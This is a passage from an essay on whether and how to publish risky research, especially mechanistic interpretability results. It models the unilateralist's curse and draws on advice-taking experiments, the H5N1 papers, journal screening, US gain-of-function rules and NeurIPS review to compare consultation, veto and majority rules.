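This discount does little harm with a single adviser. It matters more with several, because people give advice roughly the same total weight whether they have two, four or eight other opinions (Yaniv et al., 2012). The next table shows the effect for an unbiased author and unbiased advisers, with V* still at −1.

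| Advisers | Harmful release if every opinion counts equally | Harmful release if all the advice together counts for 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 5.5% |

People usually give others' opinions less weight than their own. An author who asks eight people and discounts their opinions this way does worse than one who asks two people and gives all three opinions equal weight.

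Most of these experiments use factual questions, such as the number of calories in an orange, and the advice is usually a number on a screen from an anonymous adviser. An interpretability author has worked on her result for months and may discount advice about it more heavily than the participants did. But she also knows her advisers and hears their reasons, which may make her discount it less. The exact 39% figure therefore does not carry over to her case, but the general tendency to discount advice probably does.

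Discounting advice can also be sensible. Jaquiery argues in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* that participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but live in a world where trusting people too much can end very badly. If a rival tells the doctoral student to delay her paper for a year, she has good reason to wonder why. But she can find a similar reason to doubt almost anyone who gives her an unwelcome answer, and she will seldom look for one when someone tells her to publish.

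Finally, she may keep asking until somebody approves. If she asks three unbiased colleagues about the harmful result and publishes as soon as one is in favour, she publishes 40% of the time. If she followed the majority of the three instead, she would publish 6.8% of the time. Asking until someone approves recreates the unilateralist's curse inside a single project, since the most optimistic adviser decides. She may not notice she is doing it. After the first refusal she might decide that she explained the work badly, and after the second that this colleague is known to be cautious.

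### Experiments on people who confer

Conferring can make judgements worse even when nobody has a stake in the answer. Isopi, Nosenzo and Starmer (2014), in *Does consultation improve decision-making?*, showed 342 students two paintings and asked whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky had painted each one. Each correct answer earned £1.50. 72 students answered alone, and the other 270 answered privately after discussing the paintings for five minutes in an online chat, in groups of six.

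| Correct answers | Answered alone | Answered after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 51% |
| One | 33% | 13% |
| Both | 38% | 36% |

Students who had conferred earned 22% less. They earned £1.27, while tossing a coin would have earned them £1.50 on average. Yet they tended to value the discussion most when it had produced agreement. On a scale from 1 to 10, members of the 14 unanimous groups rated its helpfulness at 6.56, and members of groups without any majority rated it 2.40.

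The chat records suggest how this happened. Groups tended to settle on the first suggestion. For one of the paintings, 65% of later suggestions were right if the first had been right, and only 27% if it had been wrong. The people who spoke up were also poorly informed. They were right about that painting 35% of the time, compared with 64% for students working alone. Isopi and colleagues suspect that the least knowledgeable people were the most confident.

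Isopi and colleagues chose paintings because the correct answer is hard to demonstrate. When one member of a group solves a logic puzzle, the others can usually see that the solution works, but someone who recognises a Klee can't easily prove it. Publication risk is similar, since a colleague who correctly senses danger in the cheaper design has no proof to offer. The experiment is a poor match in another respect, because the students working alone did barely better than chance and so the groups had little knowledge to share. Isopi and colleagues accept that consultation might work better among people who know more. The experiment also used only two paintings, and a different pair might have given a different result.

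Other experiments have been more encouraging. The American radio station WBGO (2018) reported on a study by Navajas and colleagues in which group discussion made people's numerical estimates more accurate, but only for the quantities they had discussed. In a follow-up with 100 university students, groups most often said that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together" instead of deferring to the most confident or most stubborn member. One likely reason for the difference is that people can estimate an unknown quantity by breaking it into parts, which is hard to do with a painter's style. Peers can reason this way about how many operations the cheaper design saves on a long text. Whether small companies would adopt it depends more on impressions, so a group discussing that question might follow whoever speaks first.

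Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2015), in *Risk taking and information aggregation in groups*, separated sharing evidence from discussing it. Each participant could invest up to £10, which would pay off in a good state and be lost in a bad one, with both states equally likely. Everyone privately drew a card that indicated the true state two times out of three, then joined a group of three. Members of some groups could only report their cards to one another, while members of others could chat freely. Each member then chose an investment for the group, and the computer applied one of the three choices at random.

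Almost everyone reported their card honestly. All three members chose the same investment in 14 of the 27 groups that could chat freely, compared with 6 of the 30 that could only exchange cards. When participants then decided again, only for themselves, all three members agreed in just one of the 27 chat groups. Some of the earlier agreement seems to have been politeness or compromise.

The most informative cases were those in which a person's two partners reported opposite cards. The reports cancelled out, so the person had no reason to change their investment.

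| Change after two opposite reports | Free chat | Card reports only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 |
| Towards the person's own card | 5 | 9 |
| Away from the person's own card | 15 | 8 |

After a conversation, people who changed their minds mostly moved away from their own evidence. This is the opposite of the usual finding, that people give advice too little weight. Both may be true of the same author, who could discount a colleague's written comments and then give way too easily in a meeting. The participants shared the consequences of the decision, as people do when a paper is published, but they knew exactly how reliable each card was, whereas nobody knows how reliable an expert's opinion about a publication is.

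Researchers who ask people in their own group may also overrate them simply because they share a group. In *We Are The Champions!*, Cacault and Grieder (2015) gave 192 participants an intelligence test and put most of them into random groups of four. Participants then estimated the chance that the other three members of their group had outscored three people from a rival group. Because the groups were random, the right answer was 50%. Participants who compared two sets of strangers said 55% on average, and those who judged their own group said about 61%. It made no difference whether the group had designed a flag and competed in a game beforehand or had simply been called a group.

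The participants then received three pieces of news about how the groups had actually done. After two of them, the difference between participants judging their own group and those judging strangers was no longer statistically significant. Cacault and Grieder report that participants who went through the flag and the game gave good news about their group more weight than bad news. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference within that condition could be due to chance (p = 0.089), and the contrast with the other participants is partly due to those participants overweighting bad news.

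A bias of six percentage points is small, but Cacault and Grieder expect a larger one in real groups, which last longer than an hour and matter more to their members. Their study was about intelligence, and nobody appears to have tested whether researchers also underestimate the risks of their own group's work. If they do, a colleague in the same group who will get no credit for the paper could still share some of the authors' bias.

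### How far informed peers disagree

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* includes opinions from experts who would give the imaginary team very different advice. A respondent identified only as Richard thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. It was so low on his list of worries that he assumed most objections were based on moral rules rather than likely consequences. Nanda also wanted most work published and was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis".

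Stephen Casper thought it may often be better to avoid work that is too risky to publish, because secret work can still be misused or copied. The respondent identified as Lucius, who hoped to understand a language model well enough to write one by hand, wanted researchers to agree on norms of secrecy before they got that far. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, wanted researchers in the field to share their results only with each other.

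The team would probably publish everything if it asked only Richard, and it would publish nothing openly if it asked only Soares. Hobbhahn and Chan tell unsure authors to ask a senior colleague, but they also remark that these opinions are hard to combine, so one colleague's opinion is a bit like a single draw from a wide distribution. Asking is still worthwhile because one extra opinion halves an unbiased author's risk, but the team should not treat that opinion as the view of the whole field.

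The disagreement is partly about facts that more research could settle, such as how much developers gain from understanding a network, and partly about which effects to count. Nanda sets aside the indirect effects that are Lucius's main concern. The team could ask its advisers which effects they have included, since two people who seem to disagree about the cheaper design may be counting different effects.

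A group with a wide spread of opinion can also have a shared bias. The spread reflects random error and differences in values, whereas a shared bias moves everyone in the same direction without changing the spread. Hobbhahn and Chan chose only respondents who work on alignment. They may share assumptions about how important interpretability is, which would affect the most cautious and the most relaxed of them alike.

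### The cost of telling more people

An author has to reveal an idea to get a useful opinion about it, so consultation can create the curse where there was none. If only one person knows about the cheaper design and she tells four colleagues, any of whom would feel free to publish it or pass it on, five people can now release it. With V* at −1 and no bias, the chance of release rises from 15.9% to 57.8%. Advisers therefore need to agree beforehand to respect the author's decision even if they disagree with it.

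Even advisers who agree may accidentally reveal the idea. Suppose each has a 2% chance of revealing it to someone who uses it, whatever the group decides. An unbiased author who averages all the opinions then faces the following risks.

| Advisers | Chance of a wrong decision to publish | Chance of harmful release, including leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 8.0% |
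| 3 | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 15.0% |

The 2% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Each new adviser removes less error than the one before but adds the same risk of a leak, so at some point another opinion does more harm than good. For a foundational result, two or three carefully chosen people may be enough. A leak hardly matters if the result is one more circuit of a known type, so the author can ask whoever she likes.

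The safest people to ask are those who already know the idea and those who have no use for it, although the second group may find it harder to judge. An author can sometimes get part of the answer without revealing the idea, for example by asking an engineer how much a company would pay to cut the cost of processing long texts by a tenth. This would help her estimate the size of the effect, but an adviser who doesn't know the mechanism can't tell her whether developers would have found it anyway.

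Soares would reduce the drawbacks of consultation by limiting who hears about results. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared their research freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. Members would also promise not to use the research to make AI more capable until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Elsewhere he has acknowledged that this secrecy would slow the field's growth, and has guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. However, he expects the field to reach such insights before it makes AI safe, and thinks researchers would have to start working in private before then.

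Within such a network, the imaginary team could ask a dozen people about the cheaper design at little risk, if the members kept their word. The promise not to use the results matters as much as the promise of secrecy, because without it a company could withhold a paper and still build the cheaper design.

The proposal has two weaknesses as a remedy for bad judgement. The first is enforcement. Lucius pointed out that organisations had little infrastructure for communicating securely with one another, and suggested vetting and non-disclosure agreements, or at least a custom of honour-based agreements. The second is that a large network would contain many people, any one of whom could break the agreement.

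The other weakness is that members would select themselves. People who join a group committed to secrecy probably worry more than average about capabilities, so they may share a negative bias. In the earlier example of anxious authors, with a V* of +1 and a b of −1.5, a single author withheld a good result 69% of the time. Five such members who averaged their estimates would withhold it from outsiders 87% of the time. Members could still use the result in their own safety work, which limits the loss, but newcomers and academics outside the network would not know it existed. Sharing only within small trusted groups, as James Payor preferred, requires less coordination but brings back the problem of authors choosing their own advisers.

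### Choosing advisers

Asking people with different stakes helps because their biases differ. Biases that vary from person to person act like random error, so averaging people's judgments can reduce them. Bostrom and colleagues expect voting to reduce bias for the same reason, as long as people's biases are at least partly independent.

Suppose the author has a bias of +1.2 because she is about to apply for jobs, and she averages her estimate with those of four advisers. If all four have the same bias, the group publishes the harmful result 67% of the time. Replacing one of them with somebody unbiased reduces this to 46%, replacing two to 27%, three to 12% and all four to 4.5%. One unbiased adviser is not enough if the group takes the average, so the author should look for several.

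Such people may know less about the subject. If V* is −1, an unbiased outsider whose random errors are twice as large as an expert's would approve the result 31% of the time, as often as an expert with a bias of +0.5. If she suspects that the experts share a larger bias, she should prefer the outsider. For the cheaper design, she might ask an engineer who has trained large models and gains nothing from the paper, a researcher with a permanent job in another area of machine learning, and somebody known to favour secrecy. The engineer can judge how useful the design would be, which colleagues in interpretability may not know.

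Her advisers should write down their estimates and reasons before they hear hers or each other's. Suppose the author with the bias of +1.2 tells four unbiased advisers her estimate first. If each moves 37% of the way towards it, as people do with a neutral adviser, the chance that the group's average favours publication rises from 4.5% to 23%, because her opinion now counts several times. The experiments with paintings and cards also showed such influence, since people followed the first suggestion in one and gave up their own evidence after a chat in the other.

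Discussion is still useful after the first estimates, because one adviser may have noticed a danger or benefit that the others missed. Each adviser can then write a second estimate. If the estimates have moved closer together, the written reasons should show whether a new argument caused the change. If nobody can name such an argument, the first estimates are probably the better guide.

The author also needs to decide in advance how she will count the answers. If she asks four independent people but gives their combined opinion a weight of only 39%, the chance that she publishes the harmful result is 34% instead of 4.5%. Consultation doesn't prevent this, because advisers, unlike reviewers who can refuse, can only try to persuade her. She could tell all four before they start that she will hold the paper for six months if at least two object, which would make it harder for her to explain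 away their objections later.

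## What outside review has achieved

People who say that someone outside should check a result tend to conflate four features of review: independence from the authors, expertise in the subject, access to the full result, and the power, which an adviser lacks, to set conditions, delay a paper or refuse it. A scheme can have some of these features without the others, and they correct different faults.

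Suppose the imaginary team's university sets up a committee to decide whether the team may publish the cheaper design. If the members gain nothing from the paper, they lack the bias b that comes from the team's careers. But if none of them has trained a language model, their random errors will be large. Adding experts reduces those errors, though experts who hope to publish similar work bring back some of the bias.

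Without access to the full result, the committee can judge only the team's opinion of it. If the team sincerely thinks the remark about the design is trivial and leaves it out of the summary the committee reads, the committee inherits the team's bias, however independent it is.

A review committee's power to refuse publication matters because authors discount advice. It also takes the decision away from the most optimistic co-author, but it corrects the unilateralist's curse only among the people the committee governs, since a rival team at another university can still publish.

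### The H5N1 papers

The most prominent attempt to restrict a biology paper concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people who caught it but did not spread between humans. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about altering the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both drafts (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

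The board had plenty of expertise. Its 25 voting seats cover fields including microbiology, public health, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The board was independent of the authors, although it advised the government that had funded both studies. It had no legal power to stop or change either paper.

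In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the papers should appear only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board's main reason was that the benefits for medicine and for monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The following month, the lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

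After a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication, and the US government asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the altered viruses spread. In March the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other.

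The new information seems to have mattered, since the board concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had first appeared. If so, the members' expertise could not make up for their lack of full access in December. But *One Study, Two Paths* also quotes board member Ken Berns as saying that they "couldn't make redaction work". No good international mechanism existed for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

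US policy made a compromise even harder. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that the government has treated fundamental research as either open or classified since 1985. Classifying the flu papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in an unclassified setting. The board's first recommendation therefore depended on a form of release that nobody was ready to administer. Interpretability researchers who want to share a dangerous result with only a few trusted organisations would have the same problem unless someone had already agreed to keep the list of recipients and handle requests.

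It is still unclear whether the board was right in December or in March. The episode does show that a review without legal power can delay publication for months and make authors explain their results better.

### What journals have flagged

Journals can at least keep a paper out of their own pages. In 2003, 32 mostly American journal editors agreed on voluntary guidelines for modifying or rejecting papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Rappert's *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) collected figures on how often journals and funders had acted on such concerns.

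| Who screened | Period | Submissions | Flagged | Refused as too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals of the American Society for Microbiology | After the 2003 agreement | 16,000 | 3 | Not reported |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, grant proposals | To the end of 2006 | Not reported | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, grant proposals | 2009 to early 2014 | Not reported | 2 | 0 |

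The Nature journals flagged about one submission in 2,600, and the microbiology journals about one in 5,300. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, turned down the last two proposals in the table, but only because of their scientific quality.

Rappert finds it remarkable that editors flagged so few papers, because the United States had increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of that money went to the kind of work that should raise concern. Many scientific bodies also thought that researchers were largely unaware of how others could misuse their work. Editors and referees come from the same profession, so they may have missed the same things. Nobody checked a sample of the papers that passed, so it is unclear whether editors missed dangerous papers or there were few to find.

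Even in the famous cases, reviewers favored publication. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, the H5N1 papers, similar work on another bird flu and the horsepox synthesis. Editors usually asked for more detail about laboratory safety and often printed an editorial on the scientific value of the work. Editors therefore changed how authors described their precautions more often than what readers could learn.

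*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* points out that most life science journals have no written policy for assessing whether others could misuse a paper. Editors also have an interest in publishing striking papers, which bring readers and citations to their journals.

In biology journals, at least, this record shows that reviewers have rarely refused too much. Excessive refusal is a common fear about review, because people may blame reviewers for approving a harmful paper but will rarely hear of a good one they blocked.

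### Rules that start with the investigator

By the time a paper reaches a journal, several people already know the result. US rules for biology therefore try to catch risky work before anyone funds it, and they have long relied on investigators to notice it first. Under the framework the advisory board proposed in 2007, an institution would review a project only after its lead scientist had identified it as research of concern. The board expected few such cases and thought the initial check should not take long.

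A stricter rule followed in 2017 for work that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. When an agency wanted to fund such work, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed the proposal at a higher level. In seven years it reviewed four proposals. It approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky parts of a third, and did not approve the fourth.

People who had helped to write the policy were surprised by how few proposals were sent for review under it. In a survey by Gillum and colleagues, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein still estimates that they represented many tens of institutions. Either the professionals misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither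 explanation very reassuring.

Some researchers objected to the definition, which covered work "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen. They argued that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent harm has to rely on anticipation, because it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have started. Interpretability researchers could make a stronger form of the same objection, because a team that sets out to explain how a model finds earlier passages has little reason to expect to discover a more efficient design.

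The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier rules in July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of several listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Work that might fall into this category needs further review, but the process still begins with the investigator:

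1. The investigator decides whether the proposed work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research, and attests to the answer in writing.
2. The institution certifies the attestation. If the work may qualify, a committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest analyses its risks and benefits together with the investigator.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations for all proposals it is considering, and looks for risky work that investigators failed to identify.
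4. A single independent body reviews the potentially dangerous proposals for the whole government and sends the agency a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
5. The same body may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year, chosen at random.

An investigator who deliberately makes a false negative attestation can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This threat should deter lying but not motivated reasoning. The third and fifth steps are more useful against motivated reasoning because they make someone else look at work that the investigator has dismissed.

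The new system has no record yet. The government gave itself until mid-October to set up the independent body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until January 2027 to form their committees. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, is keeping all potentially dangerous gain-of-function work paused until it sets its own requirements, according to its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

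A calculation shows how much depends on the first step. Suppose a result has a V* of −1 and its author has a bias of +0.5. Five unbiased reviewers vote on every result she refers to them and, as in the earlier majority-vote example, wrongly approve one with this V* 3.1% of the time. She publishes any result she does not refer.

| When the author refers a result | Harmful release without audits | Harmful release if reviewers also see a random quarter of the rest |
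|---|---|---|
| Only if she thinks publishing would do harm (estimate below 0) | 33% | 26% |
| Whenever she sees less than a clear benefit (estimate below +1) | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Always | 3.1% | does not apply |

If she refers only results that she believes to be harmful, the reviewers hardly help, because the cases she misjudges never reach them. Asking her to refer every result that she doesn't consider clearly beneficial helps far more than the audits do. The drawback is that reviewers would then see 31% of the good results with a V* of +1, instead of 7%. The audits in the table take place before publication; a later audit would find mistakes but not prevent them.

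Asking "Is this dangerous?" on a form therefore leaves most of the decision to the author. A factual question, such as whether the paper describes any change that would make a language model cheaper to train or run, would depend less on her judgment. The imaginary team would have to answer yes, whatever it thought of the risk.

### Review in AI research

AI research has borrowed the idea of making funding conditional on review. At Stanford, applicants for certain AI grants must describe how their project could harm society and how they would address it. A panel of academics from several fields responds, and the funder releases the money only after the process is complete. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes the first round, in which the panel considered 41 proposals. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and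 all were willing to go through it again.

These answers show that researchers tolerated the review and thought it useful, but not that it reduced any risk. Researchers also had some reason to be polite about a process that controlled their grants. The panel reviews proposals, so it could not have known about the cheaper design, which the hypothetical team noticed only after months of work. It would need to review the work again before publication to catch such a result.

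Conference reviewers see the finished paper. NeurIPS introduced ethics reviewers in 2020, when it received more than 9,000 submissions. Its organisers reported that these reviewers examined 13 papers, of which the conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. It was therefore more willing to reject papers than the biology journals were. But technical reviewers first had to notice a concern, and ethics reviewers considered many matters besides misuse, such as problematic datasets. NeurIPS later added a checklist in which authors declare whether their release needs safeguards, which again relies on the authors' own judgement. Nishi and colleagues found that, at ICLR, authors who resubmitted flagged papers seldom changed the research itself.

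Conference review also comes too late to stop the publication of much interpretability research. Many authors post a preprint before or during review, and a rejection does not remove it.

Company reviewers, by contrast, can act before research leaves the company. They have expertise, full access and the power to refuse publication, but they usually lack independence. The embargo at Google DeepMind and the additional review at Meta show that companies are willing to use this power, though DeepMind's reasons appear to be commercial. The companies do not appear to publish how many papers their reviewers stop or why, so outsiders cannot compare company review with journal review.

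Some organisations voluntarily seek outside advice before publishing. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the industry consortium MLCommons consulted outside experts before publishing its tests of prompts that bypass models' safeguards, and that it withheld detailed results for individual models.

A language model could in principle screen every paper, so authors would not need to submit their own work for review. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that US agencies adopt defined criteria for dangerous biological research that both experts and AI reviewers could apply. Reviewers using fixed criteria would at least be answering the same question.

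*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) describes the closest measured trial in AI, in which NeurIPS authors could use a language model to check their answers to the conference checklist. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and more than 70% of those who answered a survey found the assistant useful. Their most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. False justifications could also raise its scores, so authors could learn what to write to get its approval.

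This trial provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise a dangerous result. Researchers could test that by giving it old papers with known consequences, such as the induction-heads paper, mixed with similar papers that led to nothing. The model would have to be unaware of what happened afterwards, which is hard to ensure because accounts of H3 and Mamba appear throughout its training data. Sending an unpublished idea to a model that another company runs would also be unwise.

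### How much reviewers disagree

Independent review removes the author's bias, but reviewers still make random errors. NeurIPS measured how much reviewers disagree by having two separate committees review the same papers.

In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. If both had accepted papers at random, at the same rates, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who had run the experiment, returned to it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* and found that among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not predict later citations. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run the process again, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process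 Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

These reviewers judged quality, and NeurIPS could accept only a limited number of papers. Risk reviewers might agree more often, because most papers are obviously harmless, or less often on difficult papers, because reviewers get so little feedback on their decisions. Still, the figures help show whether the earlier examples are realistic. Two judges who each make a mistake 15.9% of the time, like the unbiased author facing a V* of −1 or +1, would disagree on about 27% of such results. The NeurIPS committees disagreed about as often, even though each included several people who had read the paper.

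A single reviewer gives the author a second opinion with its own random errors. Several reviewers can do much better, but only if the rule for combining their opinions uses every opinion.

### Veto, majority and appeal

The unilateralist's curse has a reverse form, in which any one person can prevent something that needs everybody's consent. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays. They also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest but mistaken estimate of the common good.

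Suppose any of five unbiased reviewers can veto a paper, and a result has a V* of +1. Each reviewer wrongly thinks it harmful with a probability of 15.9%. The paper appears only if all five avoid that mistake, so the probability that they block it is

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 57.8%

This equals the probability that at least one of five authors releases a result with a V* of −1. Adding reviewers for safety makes this problem worse. Ten reviewers who each had a veto would block the good result 82% of the time.

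| Rule for five unbiased reviewers | Good result blocked (V* = +1) | Harmful result published (V* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can veto | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Two objections block the paper | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| The majority decides | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Any one can veto, but five new reviewers hear an appeal and decide by majority | 1.8% | 3.1% |

If wrongful release and wrongful withholding are equally bad, a majority vote is clearly better than a veto. If wrongful release is much worse, as it might be for a foundational result, a rule that requires two objections to block publication may be a better compromise.

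The appeal in the table blocks slightly fewer good results than a simple majority does. But it needs ten reviewers instead of five whenever someone objects, which happens with more than half of the good results and almost all of the harmful ones. The figures assume that every author appeals and that the second panel does not know how the first one voted. An appeal also requires the objector to give reasons that other people can examine, an advantage the model leaves out.

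In the H5N1 case, the second paper passed by 12 votes to 6 under majority rule, but any one of the six members who voted against it could have blocked it if each member had held a veto.

Reviewers with a veto can reduce the reverse curse the same way authors reduce the ordinary one. A reviewer's veto changes the outcome only if all the others would approve the paper. So before vetoing a paper, she should ask how harmful the result is likely to be, given that four competent people have read it and seen no serious danger. She may still have good reason to object if she has, for example, noticed a use for the cheaper design that the others never considered. If they have considered the same use and think it unlikely, her objection should count for less, even to her.

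A veto is more useful if the reviewers share the author's bias. With a shared bias of +1.2, a majority of five would publish a result with a V* of −1 about 65% of the time. If any one of them could veto it, they would publish it 6.5% of the time, and they would block a result with a V* of +1 6.8% of the time. A veto's tendency to block too much offsets the reviewers' optimism. This works only if their random errors are independent enough for at least one of them to see the danger. A veto would be a bad rule for reviewers who were already anxious.

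### What review costs and whom it misses

Review can do more harm than good if most papers are harmless. Reviewers in the schemes described here examine work that researchers want to do or publish, so they can stop a harmful paper but can't release a good one that an anxious author has withheld. If 95 of 100 results have a V* of +1 and five have a V* of −1, unbiased authors acting without review would publish about 80 of the good results and 0.8 of the harmful ones on average. If five reviewers then vote on each of those papers, they stop nearly all the harmful ones but also about 2.5 good ones, which is a net loss.

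In this example, reviewing everything is worthwhile only if more than about one result in seven is harmful. If a wrongful release does ten times as much damage as a wrongful withholding and is no easier to recognise, the threshold falls to about one in 60. Either way, a university has little reason to send every interpretability paper to a committee. It could review foundational results and let researchers publish papers on another circuit of a known type without review. Somebody still has to sort the papers, which is another reason to use factual questions.

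**Delay can hold back safety work.** In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some research on flu viruses and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS until it had a new policy. Reviewers did not consider two of the paused projects until 2018, and then approved them with changes. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' warnings that the new policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

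Review might delay an interpretability paper that contains a better way to detect deception in models that companies are about to release. A deadline limits the delay. The new US body is supposed to finish ordinary reviews in 90 days and urgent ones in 30. While they consider the rest of a paper, reviewers could also let the authors send a safety tool to the companies that need it. If a result could do irreversible harm, though, a missed deadline should not lead to automatic approval, because a busy panel would then release the papers that were hardest to judge.

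**Reviewers have interests too.** A rival may delay a paper to finish her own, and an agency may go easy on a project it has chosen to fund. The 2017 rules moved review above the funding agency partly for this reason. The U.S. Government now requires the independent body to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. That should remove obvious stakes, such as a share in the credit, but not a shared belief that a field is valuable, since the people who know most about a field have usually chosen to work in it. A panel with mixed views is better than one chosen for having no opinions, because differing biases partly cancel.

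A company's own reviewers share its bias, since they may own its stock and they know that colleagues want to use the result. Giving each reviewer a veto would help if they are merely too optimistic, but not if they are answering a different question, such as whether publication would benefit a competitor. To address that problem, the company would need at least some outside reviewers who can read the full paper and are asked about the risk to the public. They would also have to consider what the company itself intends to do with the result.

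**Authors can go elsewhere.** The horsepox researchers found a third journal after two had turned them down, and interpretability researchers can publish without a journal. The US rules have the same limit because they govern only federally funded research. Epstein explains that covering private work would take new regulations or legislation. The rules also exempt most purely computational biology from the ban.

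Review reduces the risk even when it covers only some teams. Suppose five unbiased teams have the same result with a V* of −1, and three of them answer to a shared panel that decides by majority. The probability that the result is published falls from 57.8% to about 30%, and nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the two teams outside the panel. The reduction would be smaller if the most optimistic teams chose to work without review. The panel could reduce the risk further if it were able to ask the other two teams to wait, but it would first have to know that they existed, and asking might alert them to what they had found.
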